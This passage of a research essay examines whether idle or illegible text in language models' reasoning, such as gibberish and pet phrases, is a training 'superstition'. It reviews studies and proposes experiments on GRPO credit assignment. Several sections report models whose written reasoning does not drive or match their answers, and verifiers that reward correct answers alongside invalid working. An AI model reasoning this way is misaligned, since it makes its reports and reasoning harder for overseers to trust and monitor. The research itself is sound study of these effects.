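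Later training, however, largely determined which questions a model gave in to pressure on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for Tülu-3 8B from other saved models, after accounting for how each behaved without pressure. Predicting from Tülu's own copy saved just after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with only 19% for a model with the same base but different later training. Preference training can therefore change where a habit appears even when the habit came from earlier training.

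## Are useless passages in a model's reasoning superstitions?

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A method such as GRPO updates every token of this reasoning, but if a verifier checks only the answer, the model can be rewarded even when its reasoning is false, irrelevant or unreadable. If incidental features build up anywhere in a model's writing, they are most likely to do so in its reasoning. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, appeared in text that was scored for style.

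Training should make idle tokens neither more nor less likely on average, so it shouldn't tend to remove them. A useless passage can stay in a model's reasoning indefinitely, however it got there, so we can infer little about its origin from its presence.

### The loan decisions

In the 2025 essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argued that much of what reasoning models write is left over from training, like a vestigial organ. Reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, only samples some completions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so a passage may survive because it used to accompany high scores. Biddulph had once assumed that RL would make every token useful.

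The essay's main test used a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for following a simple unstated rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule, but its reasoning discussed other things. At Biddulph's request, Arditi then forced the trained model to begin its response with the decision:

| How the model answered | Decisions that followed the rewarded rule (%) |
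| --- | --- |
| Reasoning first, as in training | 99.5 |
| At once, with instructions that still asked for reasoning | 73.6 |
| At once, with instructions that asked only for a decision | 81.3 |

Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and blamed the lower scores on the unfamiliar format. The 7.7-point difference between the two sets of instructions gives that explanation some support, because it shows that format affects scores. But even with the better instructions, errors rose from one decision in 200 to nearly one in five. The essay doesn't give a score for guessing. If half of the applications satisfied the rule, guessing would score 50%, and the model kept about 63% of its advantage over chance when it answered immediately. So it could usually apply the rule without reasoning first, but the reasoning may have helped with the rest.

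The test also can't show whether the reasoning helped earlier in training. Suppose that at first the model made the right decision only when it wrote "The applicant is Canadian, so approve." Reward would depend on that sentence and make it more common. Later the network might learn to connect nationality with the decision directly, and then the sentence would make no difference. Its ΔP would fall to zero and training would stop making it more common, but the sentence would remain. It would now be useless, though it became common because it once helped. Biddulph describes much the same sequence of events.

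Arditi and colleagues tried many rules and counted how often the model mentioned the attribute that mattered. After training, the model usually mentioned it more if doing so had tended to accompany correct decisions before training, and less if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Biddulph gives the example of a perverse rule that rewards approving applicants whose net income is negative. A model that mentions income will probably treat a high income as a reason to approve, and so decide wrongly. It does better if it ignores income and discusses something irrelevant, such as the applicant's master's degree.

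Such text helps the model compared with the reasoning it replaces, although Biddulph says that it does not help and merely correlates with reward. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time when it discusses income and 50% of the time when it discusses the degree. Reward then depends on which one it discusses, with a ΔP of 0.3, even if the model would also be right 50% of the time with no reasoning. Training can therefore favour a useless passage because it replaces a harmful one.

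### Training without the reasoning

One way to find out whether reasoning helped a model learn is to train a second model without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this on 40 kinds of puzzle. They first measured how much a model's answer depended on its reasoning. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when it has to stop after the first $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens, then the causal importance of the reasoning is

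$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here $D$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and equals zero when they are the same. A model scores zero if it is as sure of its answer at the start of its reasoning as at the end.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers. The reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended with a score below 0.1. On a task of rearranging a matrix, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions.

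They then trained the same model in the same way, except that it had to answer immediately. On the tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and uninformative to an outside reader, this model did about five percentage points better than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, it did about 18 points worse.

This is better evidence than the forced loan decisions, because the second model had been trained to answer immediately. It suggests that on some tasks the reasoning helped little or not at all at any stage of training, so "vestigial" would be the wrong word. It doesn't show that accidental rewards produced the reasoning, since Qwen could already write out reasoning when asked.

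A useless passage may also take the place of a useful one. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the reasoning hardly mattered and had the model imitate examples of a stronger model's reasoning before the reward training. With enough examples, its final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%, and its answers depended much more on what it wrote. Reasoning could therefore help with these tasks, but the model had not been writing the kind that helped.

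### Would a length penalty remove it?

A reader of Biddulph's essay replied that useless reasoning should mostly disappear if the trainer penalizes length. Biddulph agreed that this would probably work, and thought it would eventually eliminate all reasoning on the loan task.

How well a length penalty removes a useless passage should depend on the passage's length and how common it is. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 points per token. A useless passage of 100 tokens then lowers the reward by 0.01. If half of all completions contain it, the expected push against it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.0025. If 99% contain it, the push is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. A four-token phrase such as "Let's unpack this" gets an equally weak push even when it appears in half of the completions. A length penalty should therefore remove long digressions far sooner than short verbal tics.

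*Concise-9B* (2026) shows that training Qwen3.5-9B for brevity shortened its average reasoning on two sets of problems from 12,643 tokens to 8,229. The text written after the answer was fixed shrank by 51% and the text before it by 12%, so 86% of the tokens removed came from text that no longer affected the answer. About 45% of what the trained model wrote still came after the answer was fixed.

This leftover text may still be useful. Suppose a model checks every solution and catches a mistake in one out of 20. The other 19 checks change nothing and would look like padding to anyone who read those solutions, but checking raises the success rate by five percentage points. Some of the long reasoning in *Concise-9B* was useful in this way. When both models could continue to 80,000 tokens, the brief one solved 25 fewer of the hard problems and 15 fewer competition problems, where the original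 often found the answer late. On the remaining test sets, the two models' accuracy was within a point of each other.

Cutting finished reasoning short produces similar results. According to *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models lost almost no accuracy when they had to answer after the first three quarters of their reasoning. When they had to answer after the first quarter, they kept only about half of their correct answers, so much of the reasoning between those two points was useful. Some wrong answers became right when the reasoning was cut short.

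*CALM* (2026) tested suppressing specific words. Stopping a model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" gave the best results, but suppressing all eight words on the paper's list lowered accuracy by two percentage points. A word that seems like a mannerism can matter, because a model that can't write "Wait" may also skip the correction that would have followed it.

### Solving mazes with somebody else's working

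In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning must be relevant to be useful. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes, using 500,000 mazes, so no earlier training could interfere. One model learned to write only the route. Another learned to first write out the steps of a standard search method, which lists the squares it explores. For a third, they shuffled these steps between mazes, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one.

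| Text before the route | Correct routes (%) | Correct routes after GRPO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0 | not given |
| Search of the same maze | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| Search of a different maze | 83.3 | 99.5 |

The model trained on mismatched working did slightly better than the one trained on correct working, and GRPO widened the gap. None of the mismatched model's correct routes came with a valid search, before or after GRPO. Consistency across the training examples still mattered. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the examples had mismatched working, then recovered as the proportion of mismatched examples approached 100%.

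A model may benefit from irrelevant text because it runs its whole network again for every token. Later tokens can use the intermediate results of those runs, whatever the words are, so more text allows more computation. Or the models may have learned something about mazes in general from half a million search records. Comparing these models with the one that wrote only routes doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

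If the first explanation is right, the model needs to write something before the route, even though the route doesn't depend on what it writes. The working would then resemble the duration of a pigeon's peck in Herrnstein's argument, and its irrelevant content would not be enough to make the whole passage a superstition.

Rewarding correct routes also did little to keep the searches valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on cave-like mazes with matching search records. During GRPO, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes that had a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The verifier checked only the route, so errors in the search did not reduce the reward for a correct route.

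### When gibberish succeeds

Some reasoning isn't readable. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage that includes the words "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". On science puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used "marinade" more than 8,000 times as often as people do in ordinary writing.

One explanation 1a3orn considers is very close to Skinner's. An athlete who wins some big games in red socks may start wearing them to every big game. Similarly, a model might reason well, happen to repeat a word, and then get the answer right. Training makes the repetition more likely along with the good reasoning, so the model may repeat the word the next time it reasons that way. This explanation leaves out the equally good completions without the repetition, which make it less likely when they are reinforced.

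The best-known account of something like this is *CWM* (2025), Meta's technical report on its Code World Model. *CWM* says that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but "can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on long software tasks. (A trajectory is a completion together with any replies from the tools that the model uses.)

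Luck could start such an increase. Suppose gibberish lowers the chance of success from 60% to 30%. On average, training should make it rarer. But if only one completion in a batch contains gibberish, that completion still has a 30% chance of succeeding, and if it does, training makes the gibberish more likely. The update is also large because the tokens were so improbable. Once gibberish becomes common, however, its failures should outweigh its successes. A lasting increase would be easier to explain if gibberish had stopped doing harm, perhaps because the model wrote it only after settling on a solution. The remark is a single sentence in a list of technical changes, with no figures for how much gibberish there was or how often it succeeded.

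Meta's engineers stopped the increase in gibberish by rejecting any completion that contained a token that was rare in general and had a probability below about one in a million in its context. Training on those completions was therefore probably what spread the gibberish, and this intervention is stronger evidence for that than the original observation. But the filter would have worked equally well whether the gibberish had been rewarded by luck or because it was of some use.

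As a related precaution, they removed every mathematics problem that the model could solve 32 times out of 32 without reasoning, partly to reduce the risk of rewarding wrong reasoning followed by a memorised answer.

### How much illegible reasoning is there?

In 2025 Arun Jose published a study of how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. A grader scored each piece of reasoning, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. Shortly before publication, Jose wrote in a comment on 1a3orn's essay that DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4 produced strange or illegible reasoning and that Alibaba's QwQ did so to a lesser extent, but that Anthropic's models apparently did not.

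Jose also tested the effect of removing the illegible parts. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that this considerably lowered performance. (RLVR is training by reward from a verifier.) The drop would count against a pure superstition, since removing one should do little harm. But as Jose had pointed out, it is hard to tell whether performance fell because the model lost useful text or because removing text it normally writes disrupted it, a problem similar to the one with the forced loan decisions.

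*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* has since raised a more basic doubt about these results. Anyone can download R1, and many companies sell access to it on their own servers. The new study repeated Jose's test of R1 on difficult science questions, with the same code but a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No reasoning scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original study.

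Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that badly configured servers had contaminated the study and that some of its conclusions lacked good evidence. The grader had also scored some readable but hard-to-follow text too high. So at least some of R1's apparent gibberish came from how a company ran the model rather than from what R1 learned from reward. The same problem may affect the removal test.

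### Drift, use and side effects

If strange wording is a real product of training, it might simply be drift. A verifier that checks only the answer gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller proved that this kind of reward sets no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language, whereas imitating a fixed set of texts does. They are clear that the reward allows drift but doesn't cause it.

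They also proved that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that a model needs odd words to do well, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 2.1, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of about 4.9, even if both reason in ordinary English.

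Their experiments compared small models trained on school mathematics, either by reward or by imitating worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the answer. Reasoning from Llama and Gemma helped these readers less after training by reward than after imitation, even when the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. For Qwen, the training method made almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Three models and one set of problems are limited evidence for this explanation.

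They also had separately trained copies of each model read one another's reasoning. Copies of Llama and Gemma trained by reward did worse at this than copies trained by imitation, which suggests that each reward-trained copy had developed its own way of writing. We would expect such differences under Skinner's account, but also from drift. The comparison also favours imitation because the copies trained that way had all learned from the same solutions.

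Wording that drifts because nothing in training constrains it should return when a trainer adds a constraint. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's reasoning legible to a weaker one. The method left the two models' word frequencies 37% closer together, by one measure, than GRPO did. Of the words that GRPO had shifted most, 91% moved back towards the weaker model's usage. If those words were useless, correcting them shouldn't reduce performance. However, DeepSeek reported a slight loss of performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which 1a3orn takes as a sign that drift isn't the whole explanation.

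The strange words may therefore have a use. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models trained to reason in invented tokens that belong to no human language. Qwen3-8B did worse on mathematics problems when it could write only 32 of these tokens, so text that nobody can read can help a model solve problems. The token frequencies also followed a power law, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as with words in human languages. 1a3orn proposes this pattern as a sign of a working language. It is weak evidence, though, because an urn like the one that illustrated Skinner's account can also produce a power law if the player occasionally adds a ball of a new colour.

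1a3orn suggests another use that doesn't require the words to mean anything. A model that keeps repeating a failed approach may benefit from writing some nonsense, which puts distance between the old attempt and the next one. If gibberish works this way, it should come in long stretches, and removing it should make the model somewhat less likely to find a solution. If it is only a superstition, removing it should make little or no difference.

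The reward for correct answers may not have caused the most striking examples. Developers usually train a model further to make it behave safely, and this can also change how it reasons. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were relatively infrequent in a model's reasoning before this safety training, although the reasoning was already hard to read in other ways.

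## What experiment would separate contiguity from contingency in a model?

We can't tell how a useless passage got into a model's writing just by reading it. But a developer can do what a psychologist can't do with a pigeon, which is to make exact copies, train each under a different rule, and count how often each copy uses the passage afterwards. Suppose that "Let's unpack this" has become more common in a model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, and we want to know why.

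It helps if the phrase appears in about half of the completions at the start, because training hardly changes a habit that is very rare or nearly universal. If no natural phrase qualifies, the experimenter can plant one. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on 7,377 worked solutions that differed only in the marker for the final answer, which was either four hash signs or a box. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 56 points lower when required to use the hash signs than when required to use the box. After fine-tuning on the hash signs, it scored 54 points higher with them than with the box. Accuracy under more lenient grading fell from about 70% to 55% in both copies, so a planted phrase needs a comparison copy that learns from the same texts without it.

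### Shuffling the scores

Suppose the model writes eight completions of a problem and four are correct. The verifier scores them as usual, but a program shuffles the eight scores among the completions before the update. GRPO still computes four advantages of +1 and four of −1, so every completion gets a push of the usual size, but the score no longer depends on the text. If three of the correct completions and one of the wrong ones contained the phrase, the real scores would give it a push of +0.25. The average push over all possible shuffles is zero.

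Assigning rewards by coin toss also makes them independent of the responses, but it changes the number of rewards as well. When a model solves a problem eight times out of eight, neither real nor shuffled scores produce an update, but coin tosses would produce one 99% of the time.

A model trained on shuffled scores won't get better at mathematics, so it will eventually earn fewer points than a model in ordinary training. The experimenter can correct for this by giving out, at random, as many points as the ordinary run gave for the same problem at the same step. Psychologists do much the same in a yoked control, where one animal gets food whenever another earns it.

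If the phrase's frequency rises just as much with shuffled scores, the rise can't be because reward depended on the text, and the most likely cause is the training method itself, through clipping or the optimiser. If the rise disappears, the dependence mattered, but the score may have depended on something that tends to occur with the phrase, such as checking the arithmetic. No published experiment seems to shuffle scores this way and count words.

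### Training the same model many times

Luck should favour different phrases in different runs, whereas a biased scorer, or an existing link between a phrase and a useful step, should favour the same phrase every time. A phrase that does nothing and starts at 50% would rise in all of ten runs only about once in 1,000 experiments. The test is weaker for a phrase that starts at 80%. If drift continues until the phrase either takes over or disappears, it takes over in 80% of runs, so it would take over in all ten about 11% of the time. The phrase's average frequency across all the runs is safer to use, because luck alone shouldn't raise it, even for a phrase that is already common.

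Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a small version of this test as a control for something else. They trained each of two models five times on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed and rewarding only correct answers. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of GRPO that, unlike GRPO, trains a network to predict the reward. They measured four features of each run's style: Python code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and markdown formatting. On a measure of distinct styles that can range from 1 to 5, the five runs scored about 1.04 for one model and 1.03 for the other.

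In a second condition, the reward also encouraged each run to differ from the others in these features. The number of distinct styles rose to 1.85 for one model and 2.57 for the other, while accuracy fell by only about one point. So the ordinary runs could have diverged in style with little loss of accuracy, but chance did not lead them to do so in 100 rounds of training. This counts against luck as a source of broad habits of style, but is weaker evidence about single phrases. A simple classifier could tell which of the five ordinary runs had written a solution 41% of the time for one model and 53% for the other, against 20% for guessing, so their wording did differ. The classifier might have relied on a habitual phrase or on many slight differences in frequency.

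We should expect some variation in a pet word anyway. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained from scratch with different random starting parameters agreed less reliably about rare words and content words than about common words and function words. Copies of one trained model should differ less, because they start with the same parameters.

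The runs also need fresh random numbers throughout. *Break Step* (2026) describes models that learn repeatedly from their own output, without any reward. If every round reuses the same random numbers, one phrase can appear in many samples at once, and fine-tuning then amplifies it. In seven models, a lexical diversity score fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third round when the numbers were reused, but stayed at 0.98 or above when they were fresh. An experimenter who saw only the runs with reused numbers might easily have looked for a reward that favoured the phrase.

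### Changing only the phrase

The experimenter can replace "Let's unpack this" in finished texts with another ordinary opening, leave the rest unchanged, and score both versions with the reward model. Any replacement may read a little oddly, so similar replacements of other phrases are useful for comparison. Adding the phrase to texts that lack it should have the opposite effect from removing it.

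A verifier that checks only the final number will give the same score to the versions with and without the phrase, so the experimenter has to cut each version off just after the opening and have the model complete it many times. If the phrase raised the success rate from 55% to 60%, it would take about 780 completions of each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. The experimenter should run the same test on the model from early in training and on the final model, since the phrase may have helped at first and later stopped mattering.

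If the phrase makes no difference in either model, but becomes more frequent under real scores and not under shuffled ones, it probably became more frequent along with something useful.

### Penalising it for a while

The experimenter could also subtract a fraction of a point from the reward whenever the phrase appears, until the phrase becomes less common, and then restore the original reward. If the original reward depends on the phrase, the phrase should come back. If the phrase had become common by luck, there is no reason for it to return, and another phrase may take its place. When free food resumed, Skinner's hopping pigeon began walking instead, while Timberlake and Lucas's birds went back to the wall.

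The penalty shouldn't eliminate the phrase, because a very rare phrase might take so long to return that the experimenter would wrongly conclude that nothing favoured it.

Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty would push the phrase back towards its old frequency even if the reward had no effect on it. To test for this, a second copy of the model can go through the same steps but receive shuffled scores after the release. If the phrase returns just as quickly in that copy, the penalty is enough to explain the return.

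| Explanation for the phrase | Shuffled scores | Many runs | Replacing the phrase | After the penalty ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward depends on it | Rise disappears | Rises in most | Score or success falls | Returns |
| It is linked to a useful step | Rise disappears | Rises in most | No difference | Returns only if the useful step is still growing |
| Chance pairing with reward | Drifts up or down | Rises in some, falls in others | No difference | Drifts from its new level |
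| Bias in the training method | Rise continues | Rises in most | No difference | Depends on the bias |
| Earlier training alone | No steady change | Common in all from the start | No difference | Stays at its new level |

### A marker that the reward required

Chang and colleagues tested part of this design, but the habit they studied was a format that the reward required. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to put the final answer in a box, then asked for it after four hash signs instead. Before training, 95.45% of the answers followed the request for hash signs. After training, the figure was 35, 70, 36 and 74 percentage points lower in four of the five runs and 2.5 points higher in the fifth. In those four runs, nearly all the answers that did not follow the request used the box.

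These runs differed a great deal even though the reward depended on the same thing in each, so variation between runs is not proof of luck. When Chang and colleagues asked for the box, as in training, every trained model supplied it at least 99.55% of the time. The runs varied only in how far the habit spread to a different request. An experimenter counting a pet phrase should therefore count it separately for prompts like those used in training and for other prompts.

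They also rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash signs. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score for correct answers in that format then rose by only 7.33 points, compared with 62.68 points when the reward required the hash signs. SmolLM2, another small model, gained 31.15 points with the requirement and lost 0.78 without it. Some rewarded answers still contained the hash signs when they weren't required, since the untrained Qwen model had used them in about one in six of its correct answers, but those pairings did little to establish the format.

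This favours contingency, but Skinner's account could also explain it, because most of the correct answers used some other format. If reward strengthens whatever it accompanies, the most common format should be strengthened most. The test would be more decisive with a marker that initially appeared in half of the answers.

### Dividing the same reward differently

The tests so far change the reward or the text. A trainer can also leave both alone and change how the credit for a completion is divided among its tokens. GRPO divides it uniformly, which is crude. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge the individual steps in solutions to 500 mathematics problems. In correct solutions, 6.6% of the steps were judged wrong but got positive credit, and in incorrect solutions, 51.5% were judged right but got negative credit.

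It is tempting to predict that an idle phrase will fade once it stops sharing the credit for correct answers. The mathematics suggests something more modest. If a phrase appears with probability $p$, its average push is

$$p(1-p)\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

where $c_1$ is the average credit for the phrase when it appears and $c_0$ is the average credit for whatever the model writes in its place. With uniform credit, $c_1 - c_0$ is the phrase's contingency, which is zero for an idle phrase. With perfectly accurate credit it is also zero. The difference is that uniform credit gives the phrase +1 in some completions and −1 in others, while accurate credit gives it nothing in any of them. Better credit should therefore make runs more alike without changing the average.

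If reward depends on the phrase, accurate credit will keep strengthening it, perhaps faster, because noise will no longer obscure the phrase's effect. If the phrase shares parameters with arithmetic checking, it will also keep becoming more likely, because the credit for checking still changes those parameters. But if the phrase becomes steadily more likely under uniform credit and stops doing so when credit becomes accurate, the optimiser or clipping was probably turning chance updates to the phrase into a consistent increase.

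### Following the chance of success

One way to make credit more accurate is to follow the model's chance of success as it writes. Let $V_t$ be the chance that a completion will turn out correct, given its first $t$ tokens. The credit for token $t$ is the change it makes:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = R - V_0$$

The credits add up to the final reward $R$ minus the chance of success at the start. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time. The phrase leaves the chance of success at 60%, a good equation raises it to 90%, an arithmetic slip lowers it to 30%, a correction raises it to 95%, and the final answer is right. The credits are 0, +0.3, −0.6, +0.65 and +0.05, which add up to 0.4. GRPO would instead give the slip the same credit as the correction.

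$V_t$ is hard to estimate. A trainer can stop the text at some point, have the model finish it several times and count the successes. Eight continuations at a true rate of 60% give an estimate with a standard error of 17 percentage points. Measuring a phrase's effect takes one estimate before it and one after, so an idle phrase would typically seem to move the chance of success up or down by about 24 points. These errors average zero, so they add noise but no bias toward any phrase. Reducing the typical error from 24 points to four takes about 300 continuations from each stopping point, which is far too much compute for routine training.

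The usual alternative is a value network, or critic, which is a second model that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. It uses much less compute, but its errors may not average to zero.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, avoid both by applying Bayes' theorem. Let $\lambda_t$ be how many times likelier a token is in completions that will succeed than in completions that will fail, given the same text so far. Then the log-odds of success change by

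$$\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{V_{t-1}}{1-V_{t-1}} + \log\lambda_t$$

If the chance of success is 60% and the next token is twice as likely in successful completions as in failed ones, the odds double from 1.5 to 3 and the chance rises to 75%. An idle phrase is equally likely in both, so the ratio $\lambda_t$ is 1 and the phrase gets no credit. Nobody can observe $\lambda_t$ directly, so Li and colleagues show a model the correct answer and measure how much more likely each token becomes. They report gains of up to 6.0 points over other methods on one competition test and 5.2 on another, with larger gains for longer completions. This measure only approximates $\lambda_t$, because a model that has seen the answer might write "clearly" more often, which would make the word look like a sign of success.

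### Learning from the other attempts

A value network's prediction is hard partly because it must infer both the right answer and how the model will continue from one unfinished solution. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) also give the network other scored completions of the same problem. The average score of these completions estimates $V_0$, and the network can compare the unfinished solution with attempts that took a similar path.

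The network's input must not include the rest of the completion it is evaluating, or that completion's score. When Manvi and colleagues included them, the network output the known score at every token. Its output therefore didn't change from one token to the next, so no token received credit. Other completions can be included because the model generated them independently.

The predictions were tested by stopping 16 completions at nine points each and having the model finish them eight times from every point. In the middle third of the completions, where credit is hardest to assign, an ordinary value network had a squared error of 0.29, and the network with the extra information had 0.12. The ordinary network did worse than always guessing 50%, which would have had an error of at most 0.25.

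They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 completions with each kind of credit. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong school students, and GSM8K is a set of school word problems:

| Source of token credit | AIME 2025 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 9.48 | 80.89 |
| GRPO, same credit for every token | 18.96 | 84.95 |
| Ordinary value network only | 11.46 | 80.38 |
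| Value network with other completions | 29.27 | 86.85 |

Finer credit can therefore be much better or much worse than uniform credit, depending on its accuracy. When Manvi and colleagues relied mostly on the final score and used the value network only as a baseline, the extra information made little difference. They used one small model and a value network that did not change during training.

### Adjusting credit for suspicious tokens

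Other methods keep GRPO's credit but turn it up or down for certain tokens. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, look for tokens that are sensitive to praise and blame. They take a finished solution and calculate the probability of each token three times: under the ordinary prompt, under one that calls the solution correct and brilliant, and under one that calls it wrong and terrible. The sensitivity $s$ is the larger of the two changes in log-probability. Tokens below 0.05 keep their full weight. For the others, the weight is

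$$w = 1 - 0.2\,\big(1 - e^{-10(s-0.05)}\big)$$

so it never falls below 0.8. A token whose probability changes by about 16%, for example, gets a weight of 0.87. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each completion.

He and colleagues found that more than 80% of tokens hardly responded to either a prompt praising the solution or one condemning it. Of the tokens that responded to both, over 91% moved in the same direction each time, so the changes are weak evidence of whether a token helped. The most sensitive tokens included "Wait", "But", "So" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical symbols barely responded. Giving the sensitive tokens slightly less credit raised Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2025 score from 36.7% with GRPO to 43.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 65.0% to 68.3%.

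This is not clear evidence that connecting words had been getting too much credit, because giving them slightly *more* also beat GRPO in training. Cutting their weight by up to half made training collapse. In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use almost the reverse of this method. They show the model one of its own correct solutions, concentrate credit on the tokens whose probabilities change most, and report an 8.1% improvement over GRPO. The two results don't contradict each other, since a model that sees a solution may react differently from one that sees only a verdict. But they show that a higher score is poor evidence about which words deserved the credit.

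Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, target improbable tokens instead, such as a stray foreign word in a correct solution. A token is suspicious if its probability is less than 1% of what is typical at that point. If the typical probability is 90%, the limit is 0.9%, and a token with a 0.1% chance keeps a fifth of its positive credit. When the model is unsure and the typical probability is 1%, the limit falls to 0.01%, so the method allows unusual choices. It leaves negative credit unchanged. Average scores on eight tests rose by 2.2 to 3.2 points in four models. The choice of tokens mattered, since reducing credit for randomly chosen tokens instead left the model 1.6 points below GRPO.

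### Higher scores and idle words

These studies mainly measure accuracy. A phrase that has no effect on accuracy could double in frequency or disappear without changing those results.

Lou and colleagues come closest to tracking useless text. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark errors in rewarded solutions during the first 50 GRPO updates, and those errors contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens. They report that the errors persisted, but we would expect errors to become steadily more common if every reward strengthened everything around it. Errors also differ from idle phrases because they can lower the chance of success.

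*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradients to estimate how much the score would change if each token became more likely, a quick approximation of replacing every token in turn. In a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-14B-Base had a win rate of 49.57% when trained with this method, compared with 37.39% with GRPO. When Hu, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the same token weights within each completion, the win rate fell to 32.62%.

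With another model, their method produced higher reward scores than GRPO in fewer tokens, averaging 498 compared with 605 near the end of training. Perhaps more accurate credit removed some padding. In the mathematics experiments by He and colleagues, however, completions became longer than with GRPO, so finer credit doesn't always make a model more concise. If a reward model gives jargon higher scores, a method that credits the particular words that raise the score should make the jargon spread faster.

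Finer credit can also create a verbal habit. Suppose a value network wrongly learns that "Let's unpack this" raises the chance of success from 60% to 62%, perhaps because the phrase was common on easy problems. The phrase then receives 0.02 of credit whenever it appears, in correct and incorrect solutions alike. It will become more frequent as if it really raised the success rate by two points, and more data won't average out this error as it would random noise. Uniform credit can't make this mistake because it doesn't estimate the value of individual tokens.

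Multiplying GRPO's credit by a weight is safer. If an idle phrase has the same weight in correct and incorrect solutions, its positive and negative credits still cancel on average. Lou and colleagues' method deliberately makes the weights unequal for improbable tokens. A token with a 0.1% probability might get a credit of +0.2 in a correct solution and −1 in an incorrect one, so it becomes rarer even if it is harmless. A phrase the model already favors is probable enough to keep its full credit, but some of its rare alternatives are not.

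In an extreme example, He et al. used an unreliable signal to set the direction of the credit. They showed the model the correct answer and found the tokens whose probabilities changed most. Tokens that became more likely received positive credit even in a wrong solution, and tokens that became less likely received negative credit even in a correct one. This reversed the credit for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens. Within about 30 updates, the average reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the model was repeating words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit. The habit resembled a superstition, but it was not accidental, because the credit had consistently favoured those words even though the score for correct answers had not.

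An experiment on idle habits, such as a phrase that has no effect on reward, should compare at least three ways of assigning credit for the same reward: dividing it uniformly over the sequence, using an ordinary value network, and sampling enough continuations to measure the phrase's own credit. If the phrase becomes more common only with the value network, the network's errors are the likely cause. If it becomes more common in one uniform run and less common in the next, but its frequency stays steady when the credit comes from sampling, then chance pairings of the phrase with reward caused the changes.
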